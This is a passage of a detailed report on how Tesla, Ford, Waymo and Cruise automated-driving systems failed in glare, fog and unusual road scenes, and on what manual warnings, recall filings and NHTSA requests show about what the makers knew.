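It is also hard to judge the risk from nine crashes without knowing how far the cars drove. Nine is a small number for more than three million cars, and Tesla could fairly ask how often unaided drivers crash in the same glare. The agency has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not show how many of the miles were in fog or low sun.

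Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal 'Full Self-Driving' pedestrian crash* reported in June 2026 that Story's daughter had settled her lawsuit against Tesla on undisclosed terms. Her lawyer said his client was happy to put the matter behind her, according to The Next Web's *Tesla settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit*. The settlement ended the family's claim without a trial, where Tesla's engineers might have testified about the detector.

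### What others had published by then

In 1924, the German meteorologist Harald Koschmieder published a law describing how contrast falls exponentially with distance in haze. Any engineer designing a camera for outdoor use could have looked it up.

In June 2016, after the Williston crash, Tesla publicly wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. The statement is good evidence that Tesla had thought about glare by then. The crash does little to show that glare causes crashes, because Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing trucks.

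*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) added artificial fog, rain and brightness changes to road images and fed them to neural networks that steer a car. The altered images produced thousands of erroneous steering outputs. These were research networks from a public competition and the fog was synthetic, so the result shows that such software can be fragile but doesn't show how a Tesla would behave.

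In *Let the Sunshine In*, Yahiaoui and colleagues (2020) at the car-parts supplier Valeo came closest to Tesla's later problem. They described sun glare as a common problem that overexposes the image and harms perception software, and argued that an automated car needs to know when glare is degrading its cameras. They built two algorithms to detect glare, but found very little earlier literature on doing so for automated driving. That is a point in Tesla's favour, because although the condition was well known in 2020, a company could not buy a reliable detector ready-made.

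The same year, Bijelic and colleagues published *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, with data from more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe, recorded with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and an infrared camera. Bad weather degrades these sensors unequally, so the team designed a network that relies more on whichever sensor still provides useful information. A car with only ordinary cameras can't compensate this way, because fog degrades all its forward views at once.

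ISO 21448, whose 2022 edition came out the year before the Arizona crash, is much less specific. It mentions weather, so any competent list of potential triggering conditions would include fog and low sun, but it doesn't specify how much fog a camera can tolerate.

The best evidence of what Tesla knew is the degradation detector, which it deployed in 2021, more than two years before Story's death. A company builds such a detector only if it expects its cameras to be degraded at times, so Tesla knew about reduced visibility regardless of what its owner's manuals warned of. Tesla may not have known in 2021 how often the detector would miss reduced visibility, and the way to find out was to test it in real glare and fog.

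### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Jalopnik quoted Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defending the removal of radar. He wrote that "radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, once the cameras had become good enough. He also argued that, because humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution.

The remark about noise has a serious engineering basis. Radar confuses stopped cars with bridges and signs, so its readings can conflict with the camera's, and the software then has to ignore one of them. Removing a noisy sensor can therefore improve the combined system on an ordinary clear day.

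How much radar adds to cameras depends on the weather. If the cameras supply nearly all the useful information in clear air, radar may add mostly noise. In dense fog or against low sun, the cameras may supply almost none, so even a poor radar measurement is better than nothing. An average over all driving would hide this difference, because most driving takes place in good visibility.

Radar might not have saved Story, however. She was on foot near cars that had crashed, and radar is worst at detecting stationary objects and reflects less from a person than from a vehicle. It would have been more likely to help in the crashes where FSD lost track of a moving vehicle ahead, so those are a stronger reason to keep radar than the fatal crash is.

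The comparison with human eyes is weaker than it looks because people still crash in glare, as they did that day in Arizona, even though they can squint, lower a visor, move their heads and slow down in bad light. A system that matches human vision could have the same weakness, and whether it slows down depends on whether it detects the problem.

More recently, in an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla claimed a technical breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that, in NHTSA's account, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The term suggests that the driving software uses the raw counts from the camera sensor instead of a processed picture, which could help a good deal. In the example of the van, the two pixels hold 9,100 and 9,200 photons, and the raw counts keep that difference. If a full pixel holds 10,000 photons, an ordinary picture with 256 brightness levels puts the two pixels only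 two or three levels apart, and further processing may merge them.

However, they can't restore detail in a pixel that has already filled up, remove the random variation that the stray light added, or recover light that fog or dust scattered away before it reached the lens. Tesla's reported claim was about glare, so even if it is entirely correct, it doesn't cover fog or dust. No public test has settled how well Tesla's approach works.

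### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated July 2, contains 24 numbered requests to Tesla. Several cover the timings that determine whether a warning is useful: how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare once it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide, when the alert appears, and how long the driver has before FSD disengages. The agency also asks whether the car slows down in the meantime.

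The same request also asks Tesla which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all. An honest answer would list known hazards for which the driver gets no warning. Tesla's analysis was incomplete if it had no such list before the crashes. If it did have one, it had either accepted those conditions or left them to the driver.

The agency also asked about the warning itself. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking away from the screen can hear a chime but can't see a message, so the change seems to weaken the alert for the people who most need it. Tesla may have had a good reason. If the old alert often sounded when nothing was wrong, drivers could have stopped responding to it, and they might have trusted a quieter one more. Tesla's reason isn't public. Neither is the month of the change, so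 it is unclear whether it came before or after Tesla reported the Arizona crash.

In a related request, NHTSA asked about every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they caused. For each update, it asked for the number of real hazards the system missed before and after. Comparing these figures could show whether the updates that made the system smoother also made it miss more real hazards. The agency also asked whether 15 public statements about FSD by Tesla and Musk match what the system can do.

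The request that drew the most press attention concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already handed over. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone, and asked for the related emails, tests and safety assessments. The document's content is not public and cannot be inferred from its title. According to Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case. The document might describe a single test in which radar detected something the cameras had missed, or a proposal that Tesla's engineers later refuted.

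Reports also say that Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, repeats this claim from earlier reporting. It adds that Musk later conceded in private messages that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but held that no satisfactory radar existed at the time. If the original messages confirm this, Tesla's leadership knew of this specific trade-off and chose cameras alone, but a third-hand account is too weak to establish that.

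A week before its August 12 deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and false detections, and the agency extended the deadline for those eight to September 23, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Answers about unrecognisable conditions and the yellow alert were still due on August 12. Much of what Tesla sends may not be made public. Nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

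A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which runs to mid-October 2026, lists no recall over visibility and no closure of the investigation. The recall of nearly three million Teslas announced in August concerned doors that may be hard to open after a crash (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*). Tesla has begun to release version 15 of FSD, which it says adapts better to bad weather and cuts the rate of safety-critical interventions by a factor of 25. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* notes that Tesla has not explained how it calculated that figure.

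## What do owner's manual warnings prove about what manufacturers knew?

Carmakers had described many of the conditions behind these crashes in their owner's manuals, in some cases years earlier. Because the company writes the manual, a matching warning can be evidence that it foresaw the crash. The strength of that evidence depends on how specific the warning is and when the company first printed it.

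### What Tesla, Ford and Volvo told owners

Tesla's clearest early warning was about the type of road. CNN's *The most dangerous thing about Autopilot is that it's called Autopilot* (2016), published two months after the Williston crash, reported that the Model S manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways without intersections and to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The road at Williston had crossing traffic. CNN didn't say which edition of the manual it quoted, but NHTSA reported that the crashed car had received its last software version in April 2016, so the manual in force at the time of the crash in May was probably much the same.

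The instruction implied a problem with crossing traffic, but Tesla did little to enforce it. Fortune (2017) reported from the NTSB's hearing that drivers could use Autopilot at up to 90 mph on some roads. Ford was more direct about crossing traffic. A Mach-E owner who posts as Jimrpa quoted Ford's warning, apparently about its collision-avoidance system, that "the system does not detect vehicles moving in a different direction or animals".

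Tesla warned in one edition of the Model S manual that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 80 km/h (50 mph) when the car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals one. The copy is undated, but it mentions Autosteer, which reached the Williston car in October 2015, so it is probably not much older than that. Jack Stewart quoted nearly the same sentence in *Why Tesla's Autopilot Can't See a Stopped Firetruck* (2018), a Wired article published days after the Culver City crash. In that crash, the vehicle ahead had also changed lanes and revealed the fire truck, although the Tesla was going only about 31 mph when it hit.

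In another edition, Tesla extended the warning to slow-moving vehicles and to objects only partly in the lane. Tesla's online manual page *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* still had that wording in July 2026. By then Tesla had dropped radar and relied on cameras alone, but the warning's threshold was still 50 mph. The camera system may have the same weakness at the same speed, or Tesla may have left an old sentence in place.

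The warnings about light and weather are much broader. Tesla's *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control*, from an undated Model S manual, lists heavy rain, snow, fog, and bright light from oncoming headlights or direct sunlight, and states that the list is not exhaustive. Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist* repeats most of the list for different functions. Such warnings date back to at least July 2016, when CNN reported that Autopilot had trouble in harsh weather and bright light.

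Ford's manual for the 2022 Mach-E is easier to date because Ford (2021) marked it as a first printing from September 2021, more than two years before the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. In the BlueCruise pages, Ford tells drivers that large contrasts in outside lighting can limit the sensors, that direct sunlight or bad weather could make the car deviate from the center of the lane, and that the system may not operate correctly in areas under construction. Ford also states that BlueCruise "is not a crash warning or avoidance system".

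The manual is harder to interpret on AEB. According to NTSB, Ford told owners that AEB could detect moving and stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum. It also warned that darkness could degrade AEB and that the system had limited ability to detect vehicles without tail lights at night. NTSB called this information "somewhat conflicting" and found it unclear whether an owner should have expected AEB to work in either crash.

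The manual didn't mention the fact that mattered most in both crashes, the speed above which Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles. NTSB puts that speed at 65 mph, while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts it at 62 mph (100 km/h).

Volvo's warnings vary by model. *Adaptive cruise control conditions and limitations*, a manual page for the EX90, warns drivers that cruise control can misinterpret stationary vehicles at high speeds. On the matching page for the V60, Volvo says only that such vehicles can make cruise control "behave differently". The available copies date from November 2024 and April 2025, after the Ford crashes. But Stewart's 2018 article quoted a much blunter Volvo warning that Pilot Assist, its Level 2 system, could ignore a stationary vehicle and accelerate to the set speed. Ford employees could have read that warning six years before the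 San Antonio crash.

The table gives the earliest confirmed date for each text, but the maker may have printed it earlier.

| Warning | Text dated to | Source | Matching crash | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: use Autosteer only on highways without intersections | July 2016 | CNN | Williston, May 2016; Delray Beach, March 2019 | Closely, though the edition in force at Williston is unconfirmed |
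| Tesla: may not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph when the car ahead moves away | January 2018 | Stewart | Culver City, January 2018 | Same maneuver, lower speed |
| Tesla: trouble in bright light | July 2016 | CNN | Arizona, November 2023 | Same condition, but a different model and a later system |
| Tesla: poor visibility, including fog | Undated | Tesla | Crashes in NHTSA's visibility investigation | Broadly |
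| Ford: limited detection of vehicles without tail lights at night | 2022 model year | NTSB | San Antonio and Philadelphia, early 2024 | Poorly, because some lights were probably on |
| Ford: may not operate correctly in areas under construction | September 2021 | Ford | Philadelphia, March 2024 | Same setting, different weakness |
| Ford: cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at highway speed | Not in the manual | NTSB | San Antonio and Philadelphia, early 2024 | No warning to match |
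| Volvo: may misinterpret stationary vehicles at high speed | November 2024 | Volvo | None examined here | |

### When a warning shows knowledge

A warning is strong evidence that a manufacturer knew of a problem if a manufacturer that didn't know would have been unlikely to print it. A fog warning is weak evidence because almost any carmaker would include one. Suppose 95 percent of carmakers that had measured a fog problem would print the warning, as would 80 percent of those that had never tested for one. A reader who initially thought it 50 percent likely that a carmaker knew should raise that estimate only to 54 percent after seeing the warning.

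A speed threshold is much harder to write without some knowledge of the system's limits. To use invented figures, if 30 percent of the makers that knew of a threshold would print it, and 1 percent of the others would print one, a reader who thought it 50 percent likely that a maker knew should raise that to 97 percent after finding a threshold in the manual. If the manual contains no threshold, the probability falls only to 41 percent, because most of the makers that knew would have left it out.

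Ford, for example, knew about the cutoff because its own engineers had chosen it, but left it out of the owner's manual. Ford also wrote in a confidential presentation, which NHTSA holds in the file of a 2021 investigation, that cruise control becomes less able to detect stopped vehicles when something blocks the camera. A researcher relying on the manual alone would have underestimated what Ford knew, so design specifications and test results are better evidence where available.

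Tesla's warning about stationary vehicles is the strongest in the table. Whoever wrote it knew that speed mattered and that a car moving out of the way made the problem worse. Those conditions describe a test scenario that Tesla could have run on a track. The 80 km/h figure could just be a round number, since it is a common speed limit in many countries. We can't tell from the warning how often the system failed, or whether Tesla had estimated how many people the failures might kill.

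The list of light and weather conditions is much weaker evidence. Its closing caution that other situations may also interfere could cover any crash, and a nearly identical list appears under another function, which suggests the text is standard. Still, a company may have good evidence for an item on such a list. In July 2025, Chesterton (2025) reported that Tesla had told Australian owners that tunnels were a "known-limitation" of its cruise control, after complaints about cars braking for no reason. The manual also listed tunnels, but Tesla's reply is better evidence because it links the warning to a specific fault that owners had reported.

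A warning that first appears after a crash shows that the company learned something, and it counts as prior notice only for later crashes. Tesla's addition about objects partly in the lane may be one such warning. Without dates for the two editions, nobody can tell whether a crash or Tesla's own testing prompted the change. Online manuals make this harder to establish, because a company can replace the text without keeping the old version public.

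### How both sides use a manual in court

In an American product-liability case, the manufacturer can use the manual to show that the driver had been warned of the danger. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of American law that courts often follow, allows a seller who gives an adequate warning to assume that people will read and heed it. The manufacturer can argue that a driver who ignored the warning bears much or all of the fault.

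Ford's public position is similar. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the company has repeatedly said that BlueCruise is not a crash-avoidance system and that its features don't replace the driver's attention and judgment. This is a serious answer to the complaint about the missing cutoff, because a driver who follows the manual's instruction to watch the road at all times can brake for a stopped car without knowing the speed at which cruise control stops responding to one. Such a general instruction also covers failures that the engineers haven't discovered.

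An injured person can also use the manual's warnings to show that the manufacturer knew of the danger. Knowledge matters most in negligence claims, which require a foreseeable risk, and in claims for punitive damages, which usually require that the company consciously disregarded the risk. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) gives warnings less weight than its predecessor did. Under it, a manufacturer should adopt a reasonable, safer design if a warning would leave a significant risk.

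A precise warning gives the driver better notice, which helps the manufacturer's defense, but it also records what the manufacturer knew, which helps the plaintiff. A cautious company lawyer may therefore prefer a vague warning, though one that is too vague exposes the company to a claim that it failed to warn at all.

A warning to the driver doesn't help people outside the car. Johna Story in Arizona and the three people who died in the Ford crashes had no reason to have read the manual of the car that hit them. A driver's failure to follow the manual may shift blame from the manufacturer to the driver, but it can't show that the victims accepted the risk.

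Courts also restrict the use of later warnings as evidence in ways a historian would not. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a warning or other safety measure added after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists so that companies don't delay improvements for fear of appearing to admit fault. A judge may still admit the new warning for another purpose, such as proving that the warning was feasible if the company disputes this.

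### Why engineers put warnings last

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they guard against it, and they warn people about whatever risk remains. ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, sets this order. Removing a hazard protects everyone, whereas a warning protects only those who receive it and act on it every time.

To remove the hazard of a stopped car on a highway, a manufacturer would have to build cruise control that brakes reliably at 75 mph or limit the system to speeds it can handle. With Ford's cutoff, that limit would have been about 60 mph. This would have been unpopular on a highway with a 70 mph limit, and driving well below the speed of traffic is also dangerous.

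AEB protects against the same hazard, but it is much less useful as a backup if it shares the main system's weakness. In the Fords, cruise control and AEB both relied on the camera and radar, as NHTSA notes, so a scene that caused errors in one was likely to cause errors in the other. The driver-monitoring camera is a separate safeguard, but it also failed in both crashes, which left only the warning in the owner's manual.

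A manual warning can't do much at the moment of failure, because the driver must have read it months earlier, remember it, and recognize that it applies to the scene ahead. Cruise control gives no sign that it is not responding to a vehicle, and the car holds its speed as it does on an empty road. The driver has also seen it slow for moving cars at 70 mph, and perhaps for stopped ones at 40, and so has reason to expect it to brake this time too.

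A driver who expects cruise control to brake for a stopped car has little time to find out that it won't. At 75 mph, the car needs about 200 feet to stop, so a driver who waits until the stopped car is 300 feet away has less than a second to start braking.

Many owners have had this problem and braked in time. NHTSA's review of Ford's Level 2 systems found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash. Not all of those concerned stopped vehicles, but investigators found a trend of complaints that cruise control had failed to respond to a stopped or slow vehicle ahead. Ford's manual had not prepared these owners, who often described the failure as unexpected and said that they had to brake hard or that automatic emergency braking activated.

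NTSB criticized relying on drivers to make up for such gaps. It wrote that expecting them to understand the limits of AEB while judging the risk of speeding "is not an effective safety strategy". It considers a design that keeps the driver involved a stronger safeguard than warnings against disengaging.

### What owners read and what they know

Most people don't read the manuals for their household and personal products, according to *Life Is Too Short to RTFM* (Blackler et al., 2016), which surveyed 170 people over seven years and followed another 15 through diaries and interviews. Drivers may be more likely to read a car's manual, since a car costs more and can kill them, but Ford's manual for the Mach-E is 476 pages long.

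Some enthusiasts also skip the manual. Jimrpa, who had posted more than 7,000 messages on the Mach-E owners' forum, quoted Ford's warning about vehicles moving in a different direction only after asking about it. He added that he should have read the manual.

A survey published in 2018 by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, also found that many owners of 2016 and 2017 models with driver-assistance features misunderstood them. Nearly 40 percent of those with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking didn't know the systems' limits or confused the two, and nearly 80 percent of those with blind-spot monitoring didn't know its limits or overestimated it. Most of these cars had simpler systems than Autopilot or BlueCruise, so the figures can't be applied directly to Level 2 drivers.

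Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, later surveyed about 600 regular users of Level 2 systems from three manufacturers. According to NTSB, the share who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 percent for one maker to 52 percent for another. All three makers told owners to supervise the system, so the gap probably came from something other than the manuals, such as how each system behaved or how each company advertised it.

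Even drivers who know the instructions may not follow them. In another study NTSB cites, by Mueller and others (2025), the cars required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and reminded those who let go. Drivers still triggered the first reminder every 3.2 miles on average.

NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either Ford crash or in the crashes it had investigated earlier involving Level 2 systems. If so, a better manual would probably not have prevented the crashes. The conclusion is less certain for Philadelphia, where investigators couldn't interview the driver and, according to the same report, had no information on how familiar she was with BlueCruise. It also isn't clear what familiarity would mean for a cutoff that Ford hadn't told owners about, since the San Antonio driver could have known his car well without knowing about the cutoff.

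According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, NTSB vice chairman Michael Graham said at the board's March 2026 hearing on the Ford crashes that some of these systems have difficulty detecting stationary objects. He said automakers tell drivers this only in the owner's manual, which many people don't read from cover to cover. Ford did much the same in its advertising. Ford's *Consumer Reports*, a sales page that promotes the magazine's top rating for BlueCruise, refers buyers of the 2023 Mach-E to the manual for "details and limitations". Buyers would not have found the cutoff in the 2022 manual, at least.

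In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, from the same hearing, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called for the regulator to test and rate safety technologies and put the results on the window sticker, where every buyer would see them. A sticker could show how a car traveling at 70 mph responds to a stopped vehicle, and a poor rating might push the manufacturer to improve the design. The sticker would still not reach people who rent or borrow the car, and NTSB is particularly concerned about drivers in unfamiliar cars.

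## Which unusual objects and road scenes did driverless taxis fail on repeatedly?

Because a driverless taxi has no driver to warn about a known weakness, its developer has to change the software, the map, or where and when the cars drive. Companies that have described such changes in recall reports to NHTSA include Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that halted its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

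The word "recall" is slightly misleading here because the companies own the cars and update the software themselves, often finishing the repair before they file the report. The reports are still the best public record of what the software got wrong, although each company writes its own account of the cause.

### A bending bus and a crooked pickup

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two rigid sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car perceived both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of it. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front one. The car started braking too late when the bus slowed down, because the car's software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward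 and that the rear would move with it.

Driving software should keep track of hidden objects, since a cyclist who passes behind a van is still there. But here the software gave more weight to an assumption about the hidden part of the bus than to evidence that the visible part was getting closer. Even a brief error of this kind can cause a crash. If the car and the bus are both doing 15 mph, 20 feet apart, and the bus brakes at a quarter of *g*, a car that can brake twice as hard must start braking within about a second and a half to avoid a collision.

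Cruise traced the flaw to a software release of January 12, ten weeks before the crash, and updated all its cars two days after the crash. It said the failure required both sections of the bus to be in view at first, the front section then to be fully hidden, and the bus to slow close to the car within a few seconds. That combination may be rare, but articulated buses are common in San Francisco. In a statement carried by the trucking site CDLLife, Cruise said it did not expect its cars to hit the back of a city bus "under any conditions".

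On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right, where a Waymo car coming up from behind hit it. The tow truck driver didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, neither Waymo had riders, and nobody was hurt.

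According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup's rearmost axle had a large steering angle. The pickup was facing backwards, so this was its front axle, rolling along the road with the wheels turned.

An ordinary trailer straightens out behind the vehicle pulling it. On a straight road, the angle *φ* between them changes at a rate of −(*v*/*L*) sin *φ*, where *v* is the speed and *L* is the distance from the hitch to the trailer's axle. A small angle therefore shrinks by about 63 percent over each length *L* traveled. If *L* is 12 feet, the angle nearly disappears within 40 feet. If the wheels on that axle are turned by an angle *δ*, however, the trailer settles at *δ*. If *δ* is 20 degrees, the axle runs about four feet to one side of the tow truck's path as long as the truck keeps going straight.

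The direction most vehicles point is a good clue to where they will go next. A car traveling at 25 mph and pointing 20 degrees off its lane would move sideways at about 12 feet per second, enough to leave the lane in a second. Waymo reported in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. It didn't publish the prediction. The software may have expected the pickup to swing clear or to fall in behind the tow truck. Either way, the Waymo car would have been driving toward space that never opened up.

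In both crashes, the software detected two joined bodies but used the wrong model to predict how they would move, so a better camera would probably not have helped. Cruise's report was public eight months before the Phoenix collisions, and an engineer who read it could have written tests for buses, semitrailers, boat trailers and towed vehicles.

But a test based closely on either crash would have missed the other, because Cruise's failure depended on one section hiding the other and Waymo's on a persistent angle. Even a broad set of towing tests might have covered only straight wheels. The Cruise report is therefore weak to moderate evidence that Waymo had prior notice.

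A third crash resembles the bus crash more closely, though it involved no joined vehicles. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo stopped when a police officer directing traffic signaled it to. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report, adds that Waymo found its software had not fully retained the officer's command while he was out of view.

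Cruise's software had relied for too long on old information about something it could no longer see, while Waymo's discarded such information too soon. Engineers may find it more useful to test what the car assumes about things it can no longer see than to test "articulated vehicles" as a class, because the first category identifies the software function that has to work.

### Poles, gates and chains

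On May 21, 2024, a Waymo pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) that its perception system had given the pole a "low damage score". It doesn't define the term, which presumably means an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. Software needs an estimate like this because a car should be able to drive through a drifting plastic bag but not a post.

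For the wrong score to cause the crash, the pole also had to stand in the car's path and inside the road's boundaries, with no hard edge on the map between it and the driving surface and nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. Elsewhere, a curb on the map or a parked car could have kept a Waymo away from a pole it had scored wrongly. The recalled software dates back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been there for two years without causing a crash.

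Gates and chains caused many more collisions. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last on December 11, 2024. Nobody was hurt in any of the 16. NHTSA said several of the incidents under investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025).

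Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the system detected or responded to the barriers, but gives no count for each cause. Both causes are plausible. At 100 feet, an inch-thick chain spans about 0.05 degrees, which can be less than the gap between neighboring lidar beams. A gate is much easier to detect, but the software also has to judge whether it is open, closed or about to move.

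Waymo wrote that it had already identified these barriers internally as "an area for improvement" and was working on updates when NHTSA stepped in. This is rare direct evidence that a company kept its cars running while it prepared a fix for a condition it had identified. That may have been reasonable for low-speed contacts with gates, but two years passed between the first collision NHTSA cited and the end of the software rollout on December 26, 2024. Waymo filed the recall in May 2025.

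### Recognizing a hazard and driving on

In Waymo's later recalls, the car had often detected the obstacle but responded incorrectly, whereas Teslas and Fords often failed to detect it.

One example is a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, for which American drivers must generally stop. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then set off again too early. Waymo had designed them to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, a waiting car could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

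The older feature, getting out of the way, makes sense when a city bus is trying to leave a stop. It caused this behavior around school buses only after the update combined it with a new prediction method. Cruise's bus flaw also came with a new release, so an engineer who tests only what an update is meant to improve could miss either flaw.

Waymo reported no collisions from its cars passing stopped school buses and noted that their pedestrian-detecting sensors kept working as they passed. Working sensors reduce the risk but don't make the maneuver safe. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a letter from Austin's school district about a Waymo that passed a bus "while the student was still in the road".

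The flood recall is an even clearer case of a failure to act. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a car that "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads after detecting such water.

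Waymo doesn't explain why the software allowed this. A likely reason is that the depth of water is hard to judge from its surface, and a car that stopped in a fast lane for every large puddle would risk being hit from behind. Slowing down instead is a compromise that works only when the water is shallow.

Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars failed to recognize ramp-closure signs and drove into planned work zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software in the Bay Area cars may have failed to recognize the work zone, or may have prioritized avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the work zone.

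The recalls suggest that better sensors alone would have prevented few of these events. The pole is a borderline case because the perception software detected it but misjudged how dangerous it was. Outsiders can't easily check the companies' explanations because most of the sensor recordings are private.

### Repairs that didn't hold

Waymo finished a 12-day rollout of its school-bus software fix on November 17, 2025. Austin's school district told NHTSA that five more violations occurred that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Those violations alone are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some of the cars may still have had the old version.

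Later evidence is stronger. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, up from the 19 in its letter, and that its spokesperson said they had continued after the December recall. The NTSB opened an investigation in January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the repair had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

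One explanation is that Waymo had repaired only one of several causes. It linked 12 citations to the August release, but by early December Austin had reported 19 violations and Atlanta six. Some of these violations may not have led to citations. However, Atlanta's count began in May, three months before the release, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

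According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the Waymo in the Atlanta incident that prompted the federal investigation came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it, so this scene wasn't much like a car waiting behind a bus either.

Waymo responded to the new query by saying that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that is right, it's good evidence that the later repairs worked. In the autumn of 2025, Waymos in Austin were committing about 1.5 violations a week, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). March to November contains about 20 school weeks, excluding the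 summer break, so at the old rate Austin alone would have recorded around 30 violations. However, a citation requires a camera or an officer to catch the car, so the true number of violations may not be zero.

The freeway problem also recurred. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events in Phoenix, then resumed it with new measures in place. After the Bay Area events in May, it stopped freeway driving again. It began updating the software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. The update was meant to improve recognition of work zones, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be inside one.

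Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo recorded eight more cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes. It further restricted where the cars could drive on November 6, but three more cases followed on November 9, according to Tiền Phong. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted the latest incidents had come despite a prior restriction and after corrective actions. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets as well.

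Waymo had thought about this kind of scene five months before the first reported Phoenix event. When it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its software engineering directors, noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). His remark doesn't show that anyone knew the cars would drive between cones.

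The number of vehicles in each recall mostly reflects how large the fleet was when the company filed, because nearly every car ran the same software.

| Scene | Events reported | Vehicles | What failed | Repair | Account by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus | 1 | 300 | Prediction | Software, after 2 days | Cruise |
| Pickup on tow | 2 | 444 | Prediction | Software, from day 9 | Waymo |
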